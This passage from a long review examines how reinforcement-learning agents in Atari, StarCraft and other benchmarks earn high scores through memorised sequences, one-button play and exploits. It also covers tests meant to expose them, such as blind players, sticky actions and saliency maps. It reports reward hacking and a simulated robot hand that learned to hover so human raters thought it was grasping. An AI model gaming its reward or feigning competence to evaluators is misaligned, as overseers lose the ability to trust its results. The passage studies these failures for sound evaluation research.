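| Standing still and firing (Gopher) | A predictable enemy | A less predictable enemy |
| Circling in the lagoon (CoastRunners) | Targets that reappear and pay again | Points for progress round the course |
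| Letting shields grow back (StarCraft) | Payment for repeated damage | Reward for winning the battle |
| Leaving the field (StarCraft) | A built-in AI that takes over | A boundary that keeps the AI out |
| Firing from the seabed (Seaquest) | Training that settles too early | Better exploration |

Seaquest differs from the other games in the table. Its score rewards better play, and its enemies aren't especially weak, but the agents stopped improving during training before they learned to surface.

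### Which clips get watched

One recording can show that a routine exists and what it earned on that occasion, but not how common such routines are. Defazio and Graepel came closest to giving a frequency when they reported simple sequences in most of the games they examined. They didn't say how many games or clips that was, or how simple a sequence had to be to count. The Texas team published videos that it found interesting, including some of capable play, such as a boxer that wins 100 to 9. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes because the behaviour was surprising, so their collection leaves out agents that learned to play normally.

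None of these teams defined a degenerate policy in advance and then counted how many high-scoring agents fit the definition. Two studies from 2026 did parts of this. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on the opening tasks of Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times, or if a detector found repetitive button-pressing more than 20 times. Of 1,000 training episodes, 41.2% were loops. After they added penalties for revisiting places and repeating patterns, the figure fell to 4.7%.

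The first figure is a count under a stated rule, but it describes agents in training, not finished agents with high scores. The second is harder to interpret because the penalties targeted almost exactly what the rule counted. Agents therefore had a direct incentive to stay under the rule's thresholds, whether or not their play became more sensible.

*AtariBench*, the test of vision-language models, offers a better way to choose clips because it avoids the bias towards memorable ones. For each of three models on each of 20 games, the researchers took the run with the score closest to the median and picked five random moments from it. Another AI model then judged each moment without being told which model was playing, and found errors in 106 of the 300. The judge was looking for individual mistakes, though, and an agent that fires safely from a corner might not make any.

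The same team also counted how often a model followed one fixed routine, doing nothing. When each prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash included the entire history of the game, the model chose only idle actions in 48.8% of its turns in the second half of its Breakout runs. With a short, selected history, the figure was 0.7%. This routine hurt the player, but researchers could apply the same kind of count to agents with high scores.

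### What viewers read into play

Viewers' explanations can also go well beyond what a recording shows. For *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues showed people videos of simple agents learning to cross a grid or push a box. One of the nine people they interviewed inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though safety was not part of the reward. In a second study, which collected 816 written responses from 34 people, one person wrote that the agent in a room-cleaning task had "split the room into four quadrants" to learn where the obstacles were. That agent only kept a table with a number for each action in each square and adjusted the numbers after each move.

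Hilpert and colleagues partly encouraged such answers by asking what goals and knowledge the robot had. The viewers' estimates of how much the agent had learned did follow its actual improvement. So people may be able to tell from a video how well an agent is doing and still be wrong about why.

An agent can even learn to look competent. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people compared short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. Trained on these choices, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The agents in the Atari videos had no incentive to look competent, because their reward came from the game, not the viewers.

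Researchers can also read too much into a video. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that their Seaquest agent "is not able to detect the lack of oxygen". The video shows that the agent doesn't surface, but it would look the same whether the network never detected the oxygen gauge or detected it and never learned a useful response.

It is also unclear whether the SARSA agent in Seaquest was aiming at its enemies. It had no clock or memory, so apart from occasional random moves, something on the screen must have triggered each switch between down-left and down-right. The trigger could have been the position of a shark, in which case the agent was aiming, however badly, or the position of the submarine itself, in which case it was swinging back and forth regardless of its enemies. Either way, a viewer would see a submarine at the bottom of the sea, firing left and right.

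## Players that ignore the screen

Watching the SARSA agent play Seaquest couldn't show whether it was aiming at sharks or just swinging from side to side. Another test is to measure how many points a player can earn without seeing the screen. If that player scores about as well as the trained agent, the agent's score is no evidence that it perceives the game or reacts to it.

The test takes little work because researchers need only the game, not the agent's network or recordings of its play. They can also compare one blind player's score with every score published for that game under the same rules.

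### Holding down one button

Bellemare and colleagues included 37 blind players in the first ALE benchmark, of three types:

- Random picks a random action on every frame. There is one such player.
- Const picks one action and repeats it for the whole game. There are 18 of these, one for each action.
- Perturb repeats one action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random. There are 18 of these too.

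In each game, five learning agents were compared with three blind players: Random, the best Const player and the best Perturb player. All five agents used the SARSA algorithm, four with features of the screen as input and one with the contents of the console's memory. A learning agent scored highest in 40 of the 55 games. In the other 15, at least one blind player matched or beat all five agents.

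| Game | Best learning agent | Best blind player | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 8,804 | 16,527 | Const |
| Road Runner | 68 | 900 | Const |
| Beam Rider | 929 | 996 | Const |
| Freeway | 19.1 | 22.5 | Perturb |
| Space Invaders | 250 | 271 | Perturb |
| Seaquest | 665 | 451 | Perturb |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 712 | Random |
| Kung-Fu Master | 19,544 | 578 | Perturb |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 2 | Perturb |

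A blind player won Beam Rider, Freeway and Space Invaders, even though these were among the five games on which the researchers had tuned the learning agents. An agent with 5,000 training games has plenty of chances to find the best button for a game through some trial and error.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. A car that hits the chicken only pushes it back, so a player who holds the joystick up will keep getting across. In Centipede, holding one action scored nearly twice as much as the best learning agent. Wilson and colleagues later evolved a Centipede program that uses no pixels. In some other games, players that ignored the screen won by avoiding negative scores. Doing nothing scores 0 in Double Dunk and Journey Escape, where the best learning agents averaged −13.1 and −8,441.

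The blind players failed badly in Kung-Fu Master, H.E.R.O. and Zaxxon. In Zaxxon, the ship soon crashes if it stays on its starting side, and holding down any one button scored no points. A learning agent's score in these games is at least evidence that it did more than hold a button down.

In Seaquest, the best Const player scored 160, the value of eight enemies at 20 points each. The human beginner in the same study averaged 156. Perturb's occasional random moves raised the score to 451, probably because they moved the submarine to new firing positions.

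### Measuring a score against blind play

Bellemare and colleagues also used the 37 players to define a scale. If s is an agent's score, and b_min and b_max are the lowest and highest average scores among the blind players, then

baseline-normalised score = (s − b_min) / (b_max − b_min)

An agent at 0 does no better than the worst of the 37 blind players, an agent at 1 matches the best, and an agent above 1 beats them all.

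For Seaquest, b_max is 451.1, from Perturb. The published results don't include b_min, but it can't be below 0, because Seaquest never takes points away, and it can't be above the Random player's 107.9. The best learning agent scored 664.8, so its normalised score is between

664.8 / 451.1 = 1.47 and (664.8 − 107.9) / (451.1 − 107.9) = 1.62.

The agent therefore did better than every blind player, but not by much. The professional's 42,054.7 points would convert to 93 or more.

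In Freeway, Random scored 0, so b_min is 0 and the best learning agent gets 19.1 / 22.5 = 0.85. That score is no evidence that the agent was watching the traffic. In Zaxxon, the same calculation gives roughly 3,365 / 2, or nearly 1,700, mostly because the blind players did so badly.

The human-normalised score sets its zero at random play, which is a weak baseline. In Freeway, a Const player, which just holds one button, earns 21 points, while random play earns 0 and the best human score that Hausknecht and colleagues found is 34. On a scale from random play to that human score, the Const player would rate 62%.

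No one-button player comes close to a modern Seaquest score such as the 144,620 that Ma and colleagues' agent reached. But the 37 players are a tiny sample of the ways to play without seeing the screen. Apart from random moves, none of them can do one thing early in the game and another later.

### Networks fed with noise

Hausknecht and colleagues tested more capable blind players when they evolved networks to play 61 Atari games. Some networks received the positions of objects on the screen, which the team had labelled by hand, and some received the pixels. Others received only noise, a 16-by-21 grid of random numbers.

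The noise came from a fixed seed, so the same series of grids appeared in every game, and a network could use them to tell which step it was on. It could learn to jump at the pattern for step 40 and duck at the pattern for step 60. Because the game was also deterministic, evolution could build up a memorised sequence of actions in the network's roughly 117,000 weights.

Noise-fed networks got the highest score of any evolved network in seven of the 61 games: Asteroids, Berzerk, Defender, H.E.R.O., Solaris, Video Pinball and Yars' Revenge. In Video Pinball, the best of them scored 426,194, about seven and a half times the best human score the team could find. In Freeway, where the traffic is the same every time, they scored between 28 and 30. In Seaquest, the best one scored 860, more than the best learning agent of 2012 did, but the network's games could last nearly three times as long.

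Networks given the objects' locations did better overall. Hausknecht and colleagues compared inputs by how many standard deviations each score was above or below the game's average. On this measure, NEAT, an algorithm that evolves both the wiring and the weights of a network, averaged 0.67 with objects and 0.09 with noise. They concluded that networks with object input had learned general concepts that worked better than memorising a sequence.

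That conclusion is reasonable, but noise may also be hard to use for timing moves. Consecutive grids look nothing alike, so a network has to cancel out its input just to keep pressing the same button. The evidence was weaker for pixels, which only one of the algorithms, HyperNEAT, could handle. It averaged −0.46 with pixels and −0.78 with noise, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the scores alone are not enough to be confident that seeing the screen helped it at all.

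### The Brute

Evolution finds a memorised sequence only indirectly. The Brute, the algorithm that stores its past games in a tree, searches for one on purpose. Machado and colleagues describe how it identifies its situation by the full history of the game so far:

h_t = a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, o_t

where a stands for an action and o for an observation. To choose an action, the Brute works backwards from the ends of the tree's branches, giving each action the value of the best continuation it has found so far, and it usually takes the most valuable one.

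The observations in the history add no information in a deterministic game, because the actions already determine what will appear on the screen. In an early test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games, even though it had no way of handling an unfamiliar screen. This was a more serious problem for the benchmark than the held buttons had been.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues responded by adding sticky actions to the ALE. Let a_t be the action the agent chooses at frame t and A_t the action the game carries out. Then

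A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς
A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

where ς is the stickiness, which they set to 0.25. If an agent switches to a new action and sticks with it, the chance that the old action lasts exactly k extra frames is ς^k × (1 − ς). The average delay is ς / (1 − ς), or a third of a frame, which is less than six thousandths of a second.

A delay that short would hardly bother a person, but delays accumulate over a memorised sequence. Each change of action takes effect on time with probability 0.75, so a sequence with 20 changes runs exactly as recorded only about 0.3% of the time (0.75^20).

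The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of play. For comparison, it includes the blind scores from Bellemare and colleagues' deterministic games.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Random | Best Const | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 288 | 650 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 435 | 996 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
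| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 108 | 160 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 156 | 245 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute does about as well as random play in all five games. Late actions alone probably don't explain the drop, since a delay of one frame is often harmless. The Brute also looks up its next move by the exact history, so any difference on the screen can put it on a branch it has never visited. A player that kept following its list of actions regardless might lose less of its score.

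DQN's score fell 11% in Asterix and barely changed in the other games. The score of a SARSA agent with richer screen features than the 2012 versions fell 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. This agent may have relied a little on determinism, or the controls may have become harder to use.

Machado and colleagues used sticky actions in training as well as scoring, so DQN's results show that the method can learn to score well when the game varies. They don't show whether a DQN agent trained in the deterministic game had memorised anything. Machado and colleagues also reproduce results from an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, who compared networks that had memorised the game with networks trained under some random disturbance. The memorising networks did better when nothing varied, but significantly worse under several mild forms of randomness.

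If a player holds down one button, both lines of the formula give the same action, except possibly for a short delay at the start. The Const scores in the table should therefore be roughly the same in the sticky version, where all of them would beat the Brute. Sticky actions make long memorised sequences much harder to replay, but researchers who use them still need to check separately what score a player gets by holding down one button.

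### Other ways to vary an Atari game

Some researchers vary only how the game starts. With no-op starts, the game opens with a random number of idle steps, after which the agent has full control of its actions. The effect of these starts differs from game to game, and they have no effect in Freeway. With human starts, the agent takes over at a random point in a person's recorded game. These starts can put the agent in much more varied situations, but someone has to choose them, and the choice affects the scores. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score 21 points.

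After either kind of start, the game is deterministic again, so an agent could still rely on a memorised sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues mention Q*bert as a game in which an agent might exploit a bug with a perfectly timed sequence. Neither kind of start would disturb that timing once the game was under way.

Other researchers add randomness throughout the game. One method sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one, which can be fatal in Q*bert, where a single wrong hop takes the player off the pyramid. It would also make a Const player much like a Perturb player, and in Seaquest that nearly triples the best score. Another method makes each action last a random number of frames. The agent then can't respond to anything that happens before the action ends, whereas with sticky actions it can choose a new action at any time. Random durations don't affect a player that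 holds down one button either.

### StarCraft teams with only a clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles against a fairly weak scripted opponent, had a similar problem. Ellis and colleagues used two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to train teams whose members knew only the time step and which member they were. They compared these blind teams with teams that also received the usual observations of allies and enemies. They tried QMIX only on the battles that the blind MAPPO teams hadn't completely solved.

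| Battle | Result for the blind teams |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | As good as the sighted teams, with MAPPO |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | High win rates, but well below the sighted teams |
| 2c_vs_64zg | No learning with MAPPO, good results with QMIX |
| corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No good policy with either algorithm |

(The names list the units, so 2s3z is a battle with two stalkers and three zealots on each side.)

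The blind teams did worse overall, but they learned a good policy in all but four of the battles. The algorithms got different results in 2c_vs_64zg, and if Ellis and colleagues had tried only MAPPO, they might have concluded that no blind team could win that battle. A blind team's failure shows only that one training method didn't find a good sequence of actions, so the four battles in the last row may also be winnable blind.

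The blind teams also had some help in training because, as is usual in SMAC, the algorithms could use a view of the whole battlefield while learning. The teams had to do without it only during play. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes a physical experiment in which information similarly helped an agent find a routine but wasn't needed to carry it out. The agent learned to control the drag on an object in a flow, and measurements of the flow made it much better at finding a good policy. But when the researchers replayed its recorded actions five times without any observations, average performance was about the same.

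Ellis and colleagues also tested how much the observations mattered to teams that had them. They started with a trained QMIX team's value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. They then hid some or all of its inputs and trained a second model to reproduce its predictions from the rest. With everything hidden except the time step, the typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of the battle and peaked at about 15%. That was not much worse than with nothing hidden.

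So the clock was enough to predict roughly how well the battle was going. This is weaker evidence that the clock was enough to choose actions. Two actions may differ in value by only a few percent, so a model could predict the value well and still lack the information needed to choose which enemy to shoot.

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) shows why the clock is so useful. Phan, Ritz and colleagues recorded what teams acting at random observed in the first five steps of 1,000 battles. The observations at the start were so similar from battle to battle that the time step alone was nearly enough to tell one situation from the next.

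They then built a harder version, MessySMAC, which begins with random steps (up to ten or more, depending on the setting) and reverses the sign of some of the observed values. The random steps make observations more useful, because the teams can't know in advance where everyone will be. But the reversed signs make observations less informative, and on their own would tend to favour a team that ignores them.

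SMACv2, the replacement by Ellis and colleagues, randomizes the unit types and starting positions in each battle. In some battles the enemy's positions mirror the team's, and in others enemies surround the team from four diagonals. SMACv2 also gives each unit type its true attack and sight ranges, whereas SMAC used the same fixed ranges for all types.

A blind team, again based on MAPPO, couldn't learn a good policy for any SMACv2 battle, including those that sighted teams often won. In the value test, hiding everything had increased the error by at most 7% of the average value in SMAC. In the SMACv2 battles tested, the increase was at least 12%, and the enemies' health was the most important single feature.

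### Blind tests from 2025 and 2026

A blind player may not even need a clock. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained teams whose members received no input at all, not even the time step or their own past actions. The blind agents still earned substantial rewards in some tasks in MaBrax, where several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body and try to move it forward.

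The same researchers designed a prediction game in which looking ought to help. Each of four agents sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step, then chooses an action and predicts what the other agents will do. The agents share a reward for correct predictions. Sighted agents scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without it, while blind agents scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without it.

The blind agents could do this because they had trained together. If every agent settles into a fixed pattern of actions, the others can learn to predict it without looking. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed their own rules, all the scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. The sighted agents did no better than the blind ones, although they could see what their new partners were doing.

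Some recent benchmarks for general-purpose AI models include a blind test from the start. *CogArena* (2026) gives models a series of interactive psychology experiments and also runs a script that presses random valid keys. In an early run, the script passed some measures too easily, so the researchers tightened two, replaced one and dropped another. In the later run, the script averaged 31.31 on the benchmark's overall score, partly because it always got full marks for reaching the end. A model that scores about 31 has therefore shown very little. However, the script passed each specific behavioural measure in fewer than half of its sessions.

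*Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models carry out tasks in simulated environments. When the researchers replaced every image with a black one, GPT-6 Astra completed 1.0% of one set of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 0.7%. GPT-6 Astra still averaged 25.1% on a measure of partial progress, which suggests that a model can make some progress on a task by guessing but can rarely finish it.

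The researchers conclude that the benchmark requires visual perception. The test supports that conclusion for models that have not practised the tasks. It is less severe than the StarCraft test, though, because Ellis and colleagues trained their blind teams on the battles themselves, giving them the chance to find a sequence of actions that worked. A model that had practised these tasks without seeing the screen might complete more of them.

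### Needing to look and looking

When a blind player does well, the test is at fault, but the result doesn't show that any particular sighted agent ignores the screen. In 2s3z, a team that chooses targets by watching the enemies' health might win as often as a team that replays a fixed list of actions, and the win rate would then not distinguish them. DQN's 32 points in Freeway are more than any one-button player can get, since those players score at most 22.5, but a network that received noise instead of the screen reached 30 with a memorised sequence.

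To find out whether the sighted agents in the prediction game were using what they saw, Tessera and colleagues measured the mutual information between observations O and actions A:

I(O; A) = Σ p(o, a) × log [ p(o, a) / (p(o) × p(a)) ]

Here p(o, a) is how often observation o and action a occur together, and p(o) and p(a) are how often each occurs overall. The measure is zero when knowing the observation doesn't help predict the action, as with an agent that always does the same thing. In the prediction game it was low compared with its maximum of 8, so the sighted agents were mostly ignoring their observations too.

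The researchers then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point in each game. Mutual information rose considerably, agents with memory learned to predict the cycles, and blind agents failed. The same kinds of network had been able to use their observations in the original game, but had little need to.

Agents can also use information that they don't need. A later audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), compared matched pairs of trained agents on 37 cooperative tasks. One agent in each pair could remember earlier observations, and the other could react only to the current one. Memory reliably improved the score in only 43% of the tasks, but in every task the agents' actions depended to some extent on what had happened earlier. Someone who looked only at the scores might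 have assumed that agents in the other 57% ignored the past.

Mutual information can instead be misleadingly high when a game is deterministic. A noise-fed network that has memorised a sequence of moves still chooses its actions from its input, so the mutual information between input and actions would be high even though the input contains nothing about the game. It would also be high for an Atari agent that uses the real screen only as a cue for its memorised moves.

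## Reading the learned policy

An agent that responds to the game and one that uses the screen only as a cue for memorised moves can have the same score, and their actions can depend on the screen to the same degree. They differ in the rule that turns a screen into an action. A person can read that rule if the policy is a small program, but not if it is a neural network with a million weights, so researchers either probe the network from outside or train a simpler policy to replace it.

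### Evolved programs for Atari games

Wilson and colleagues evolved their Atari players in a form that people could read afterwards. They used Cartesian genetic programming, which builds a program from a row of small processing steps, or nodes. Each program had 40 nodes, and four numbers defined each node: two set where its inputs came from, one chose its function and one set a parameter p. Node n computes

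out_n = p_n × f_n(out_x, out_y, p_n)

where out_x and out_y are the values it takes in, from other nodes or from the screen. The functions are basic operations, such as adding two values, taking an average or picking the larger of two numbers.

The screen enters the program as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each legal action has an output node, and the game carries out the action whose node has the highest value. Evolution began with random numbers, changed some of them in each copy and tried 10,000 programs in a run. Usually only a small portion of a program's nodes connects to an output, so a reader can ignore the others and watch the values of the connected nodes during play to see what triggers each action.

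In Kung-Fu Master, where the player fights off a stream of attackers, one of the best programs alternates between a crouching punch and a sideways step. It usually chooses the punch from the average value of one colour over the whole screen, which can't show where an enemy is or how high a bullet is flying. The program is closed-loop because it uses the screen, but it uses very little of the information on it. The punch alone is enough to defeat the enemies and avoid half the bullets, and the step sometimes dodges an attack at close range.

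This strategy can score 57,800. Five runs of evolution averaged 57,400, while a professional human tester scored 22,736 and the best neural network in the comparison scored 40,835.

A Centipede program from early in evolution is simpler still. Its only live output is down-left-and-fire, and the outputs for all other actions lead to nothing or to a constant zero. It therefore moves to the bottom left corner, which is safe from most enemies, and fires on every frame. A reader can be certain of this from the diagram alone.

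Wilson and colleagues call this program's score high but give no figure. The final Centipede programs averaged 24,708 points. They did use the screen to dodge approaching enemies, but most returned to the corner routine afterwards.

Unlike the other two programs, the Boxing program that pins its opponent against the ropes places its punches according to where the opponent is. It also processes the pixels much more heavily than they do. A boxer that punched the same spot all match would probably miss most of the time, whereas in Kung-Fu Master the enemies walk into the punch. The Boxing program averaged 38.4, against 4.3 for the human tester.

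Wilson and colleagues were uneasy about how simple some of the programs were, writing that agents like the crouching puncher "do not seem as if they have learned about the game". Yet the puncher had found the best attack in the game, and although its program contains almost nothing else, it beat the first author's normal play.

### Blurring the screen to see what matters

For neural networks, the most common substitute for reading the rule is a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by disturbing the image:

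1. Give the network the current frame and record its preference score for each action.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame around one point and record the scores again.
3. Take half the sum of the squared changes as the saliency of that point.
4. Repeat this for points five pixels apart, and colour the frame according to the results.

If u_a is the preference score for action a, the saliency of the point (i, j) is

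S(i, j) = ½ Σ_a [u_a(original) − u_a(blurred at i, j)]²

Suppose a Pong network's scores for up, down and stay are 2, 0 and 1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 1. The saliency of the ball is then ½ × (1 + 4 + 0) = 2.5. If blurring an empty corner changes nothing, the corner's saliency is 0.

Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because covering a patch with a grey square would add new edges and colours. Blurring the ball mostly makes its position less certain. They made a second map for the network's estimate of future reward. Ellis and colleagues studied the same kind of estimate in StarCraft by hiding the inputs to it.

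They also tried the method on agents whose weakness they knew in advance. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added a few pixels to the top of each frame that revealed the expert's next move. Control networks got random pixels there. All the networks played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished them, because they highlighted the added pixels only for the networks given the hints.

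Maps like these can also help non-experts. The researchers showed 31 students videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. Every student saw the agents without maps first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing them a second time. The cheating pixels were also an easy case, since they had a fixed place on the screen and no other purpose.

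### The winning shot in Pong

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. They first thought from the videos that the agent was luring the opponent's paddle towards the bottom of the screen and then aiming high.

The saliency maps suggested instead that, as the ball approached, the agent's choice depended on little besides the position of its own paddle. Blurring the ball hardly changed that choice. The ball dominated the map only after the shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to win points with "a precise series of actions" that relied on the game being deterministic, and had overfitted to this opponent.

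That would explain the maps well. An agent luring its opponent would need to track the opponent's position, but an agent replaying a sequence would only need to track its progress, which it could do from the position of its own paddle.

But the maps are weaker evidence than they seem. The network had a memory, and the method blurred only the current frame. An agent that had followed the ball in earlier frames would already know roughly where it was going, so blurring one frame might have little effect on its choices. Greydanus and colleagues also tried shrinking the contents of the memory by 1%, and this changed the agent's choices most just before the ball reached the paddle. That fits an agent that remembers the ball's path, although they warn that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. The ball also lit up on the maps after the shot, when neither paddle could affect the result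 any more, so a bright patch isn't necessarily something the agent needs to play well.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that Pong agents can learn to position themselves based on where the enemy's paddle is, since that paddle always follows the ball. Researchers can expose this habit by altering the enemy.

### Fully and partly trained agents

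Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, saw a similar winning shot in their own Pong agent. They compared that agent, trained for at least 40 million frames, with one trained for 500,000.

Their maps came from Grad-CAM, a method that leaves the image alone. The last image-processing layer of a network produces several coarse grids of responses, L_1, L_2 and so on. Grad-CAM works out how much the score for action a would rise if the responses in each grid were slightly stronger, averages this over the grid to get a weight α_k, and adds up the weighted grids:

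map_a = ELU(Σ_k α_k × L_k)

ELU leaves positive values unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards a small limit. The bright areas of the map are those that pushed the network towards action a.

| Agent | Average score over 100 games | Variance | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 21.00 | 0.00 | Won each point with one hit, then retreated to the lower right corner |
| Partly trained | 14.99 | 0.09 | Followed the ball up and down |

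After the first point, which could vary, the fully trained agent played every point the same way, hitting the ball high so that it bounced off the wall and down past the opponent. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that this agent was waiting to use a strategy that worked and mostly wasn't reacting to the ball. If they are right, it responded to the ball less than the partly trained agent did. That agent scored lower, but its maps lit up on the ball and its paddle moved to match.

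The zero variance is no evidence of memorising, because 21 is the maximum score and any agent that never loses a point would get it every time. More surprisingly, the partly trained agent's scores hardly differed over 100 games, so it was probably playing nearly the same game each time, even though it followed the ball. Both agents always took their preferred action and the game had no sticky actions, so an agent can be fully responsive and still repeat itself.

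To compare the two agents on the same screens, one of the researchers played a game and both networks processed the frames. The fully trained agent would rarely see such screens in its own games, so its maps may not show what it relies on when it makes the winning shot. The repeated rallies are better evidence of a routine than the maps are.

More training didn't always reduce an agent's attention to the action on screen. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the fully trained agent averaged 4,659 points and the partly trained one 1,597, and the fully trained agent's maps highlighted the enemies more.

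The team's Seaquest agent averaged 1,749 points but never learned to surface for air. In the frames before it suffocated, its Grad-CAM maps showed no strong response to the oxygen gauge. Videos couldn't show whether Chrabaszcz and colleagues' Seaquest agent detected its gauge. A map like this is at least some evidence that an agent doesn't, but it shows only what favoured one particular action, so a network could detect the gauge without the map showing it.

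### The case against saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. They list as untested the claim that the Pong agent had learned a precise series of actions.

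Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. One says that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it, and it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend putting claims in a form that can fail:

X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B.

An experimenter can then change the state of the game and see whether the prediction holds. Atrey and colleagues used a reimplementation of Atari games that let them move objects or change the score directly, so every screen was one the game could have drawn. Blurring, by contrast, produces images that the game could never draw, and a network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it plays.

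Their first test used Breakout, where good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball up through it. Saliency maps tend to light up around the tunnel. If this means that the agent aims at tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, and the saliency around the tunnel fell when the tunnel moved left and rose when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle too didn't restore the original pattern. The agent might still aim at tunnels in some places, but it hadn't learned a concept of a tunnel that applied anywhere in the wall.

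The second test bears more directly on memorised play. Amidar is a maze game a bit like Pac-Man, and the agent's saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues suggested that, since the game is deterministic, the agent might be using the score to look up its next move. They tried resetting the displayed score to zero every so often, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less in every case, by differing amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same.

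So the map didn't show which changes would hurt the agent most, but it did highlight something that mattered, because the agent played worse when only the displayed score was wrong. Most Atari agents have no clock, and a score that rises through the game could serve as one. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since unfamiliar digits could also disrupt a network that wasn't using the score in any systematic way.

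The third test did not support the impression that enemies in Amidar lit up more in the saliency maps as they came near the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. Moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. Greydanus and colleagues used them this way in Ms. Pac-Man. Their maps suggested that a weak agent wasn't tracking the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the agent wasn't penalized for being caught.

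### Replies to the critique

Saliency maps can be tested. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five ways of making maps by disturbing the image, using agents trained on four Atari games. They tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned, since a map that looks the same for a trained and a scrambled network can't explain the training. They also tested whether removing the areas marked as important changed the agent's decisions. One of the five methods had problems with the first test, and they proposed a fix. Tests like these make a map a more reliable account of what affects the network, but a person still has to work out why those areas matter.

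Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, largely accept the critique and build the missing experiments into the method. They add up the saliency over each object, such as the ball or the bricks, track each object's share through training, and test what the shares predict.

In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and its relative QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the bricks' colour made the DQN and QR-DQN agents lose nearly all of their score at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which had little saliency, didn't measurably affect any of the agents. QR-DQN scored around 400 points in the normal game, about the same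 as A2C and PPO, so those scores didn't reveal its sensitivity to brick colour.

Researchers trained simulated arms to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. Because the buttons never moved, the agents could learn their positions and press them without looking, though they still had to look at the display. They relied more on the sense of their own joints and muscles than on vision. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random, saliency on the buttons rose. The new agents also scored much worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents, because the task was harder. They paid more attention to the buttons because the task had changed, and doing so on the original task would have added little to their scores.

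Another limitation is harder to fix with better maps. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a saliency map explains each decision by the current state alone and leaves out the agent's plan or goal. A map of any single frame can't show whether the Pong agent was luring its opponent, because such a plan would unfold over many frames.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

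Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by starting with a readable policy. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained simple policies to copy the choices of expert networks. Some were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is above a certain height. Others were linear formulas or very small networks.

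A student trained only on the expert's games does badly, because its first mistake can lead to a state the expert never reached. The more successful methods let the student play, record the action the expert would have taken in each state the student reached, and retrain the student on those actions.

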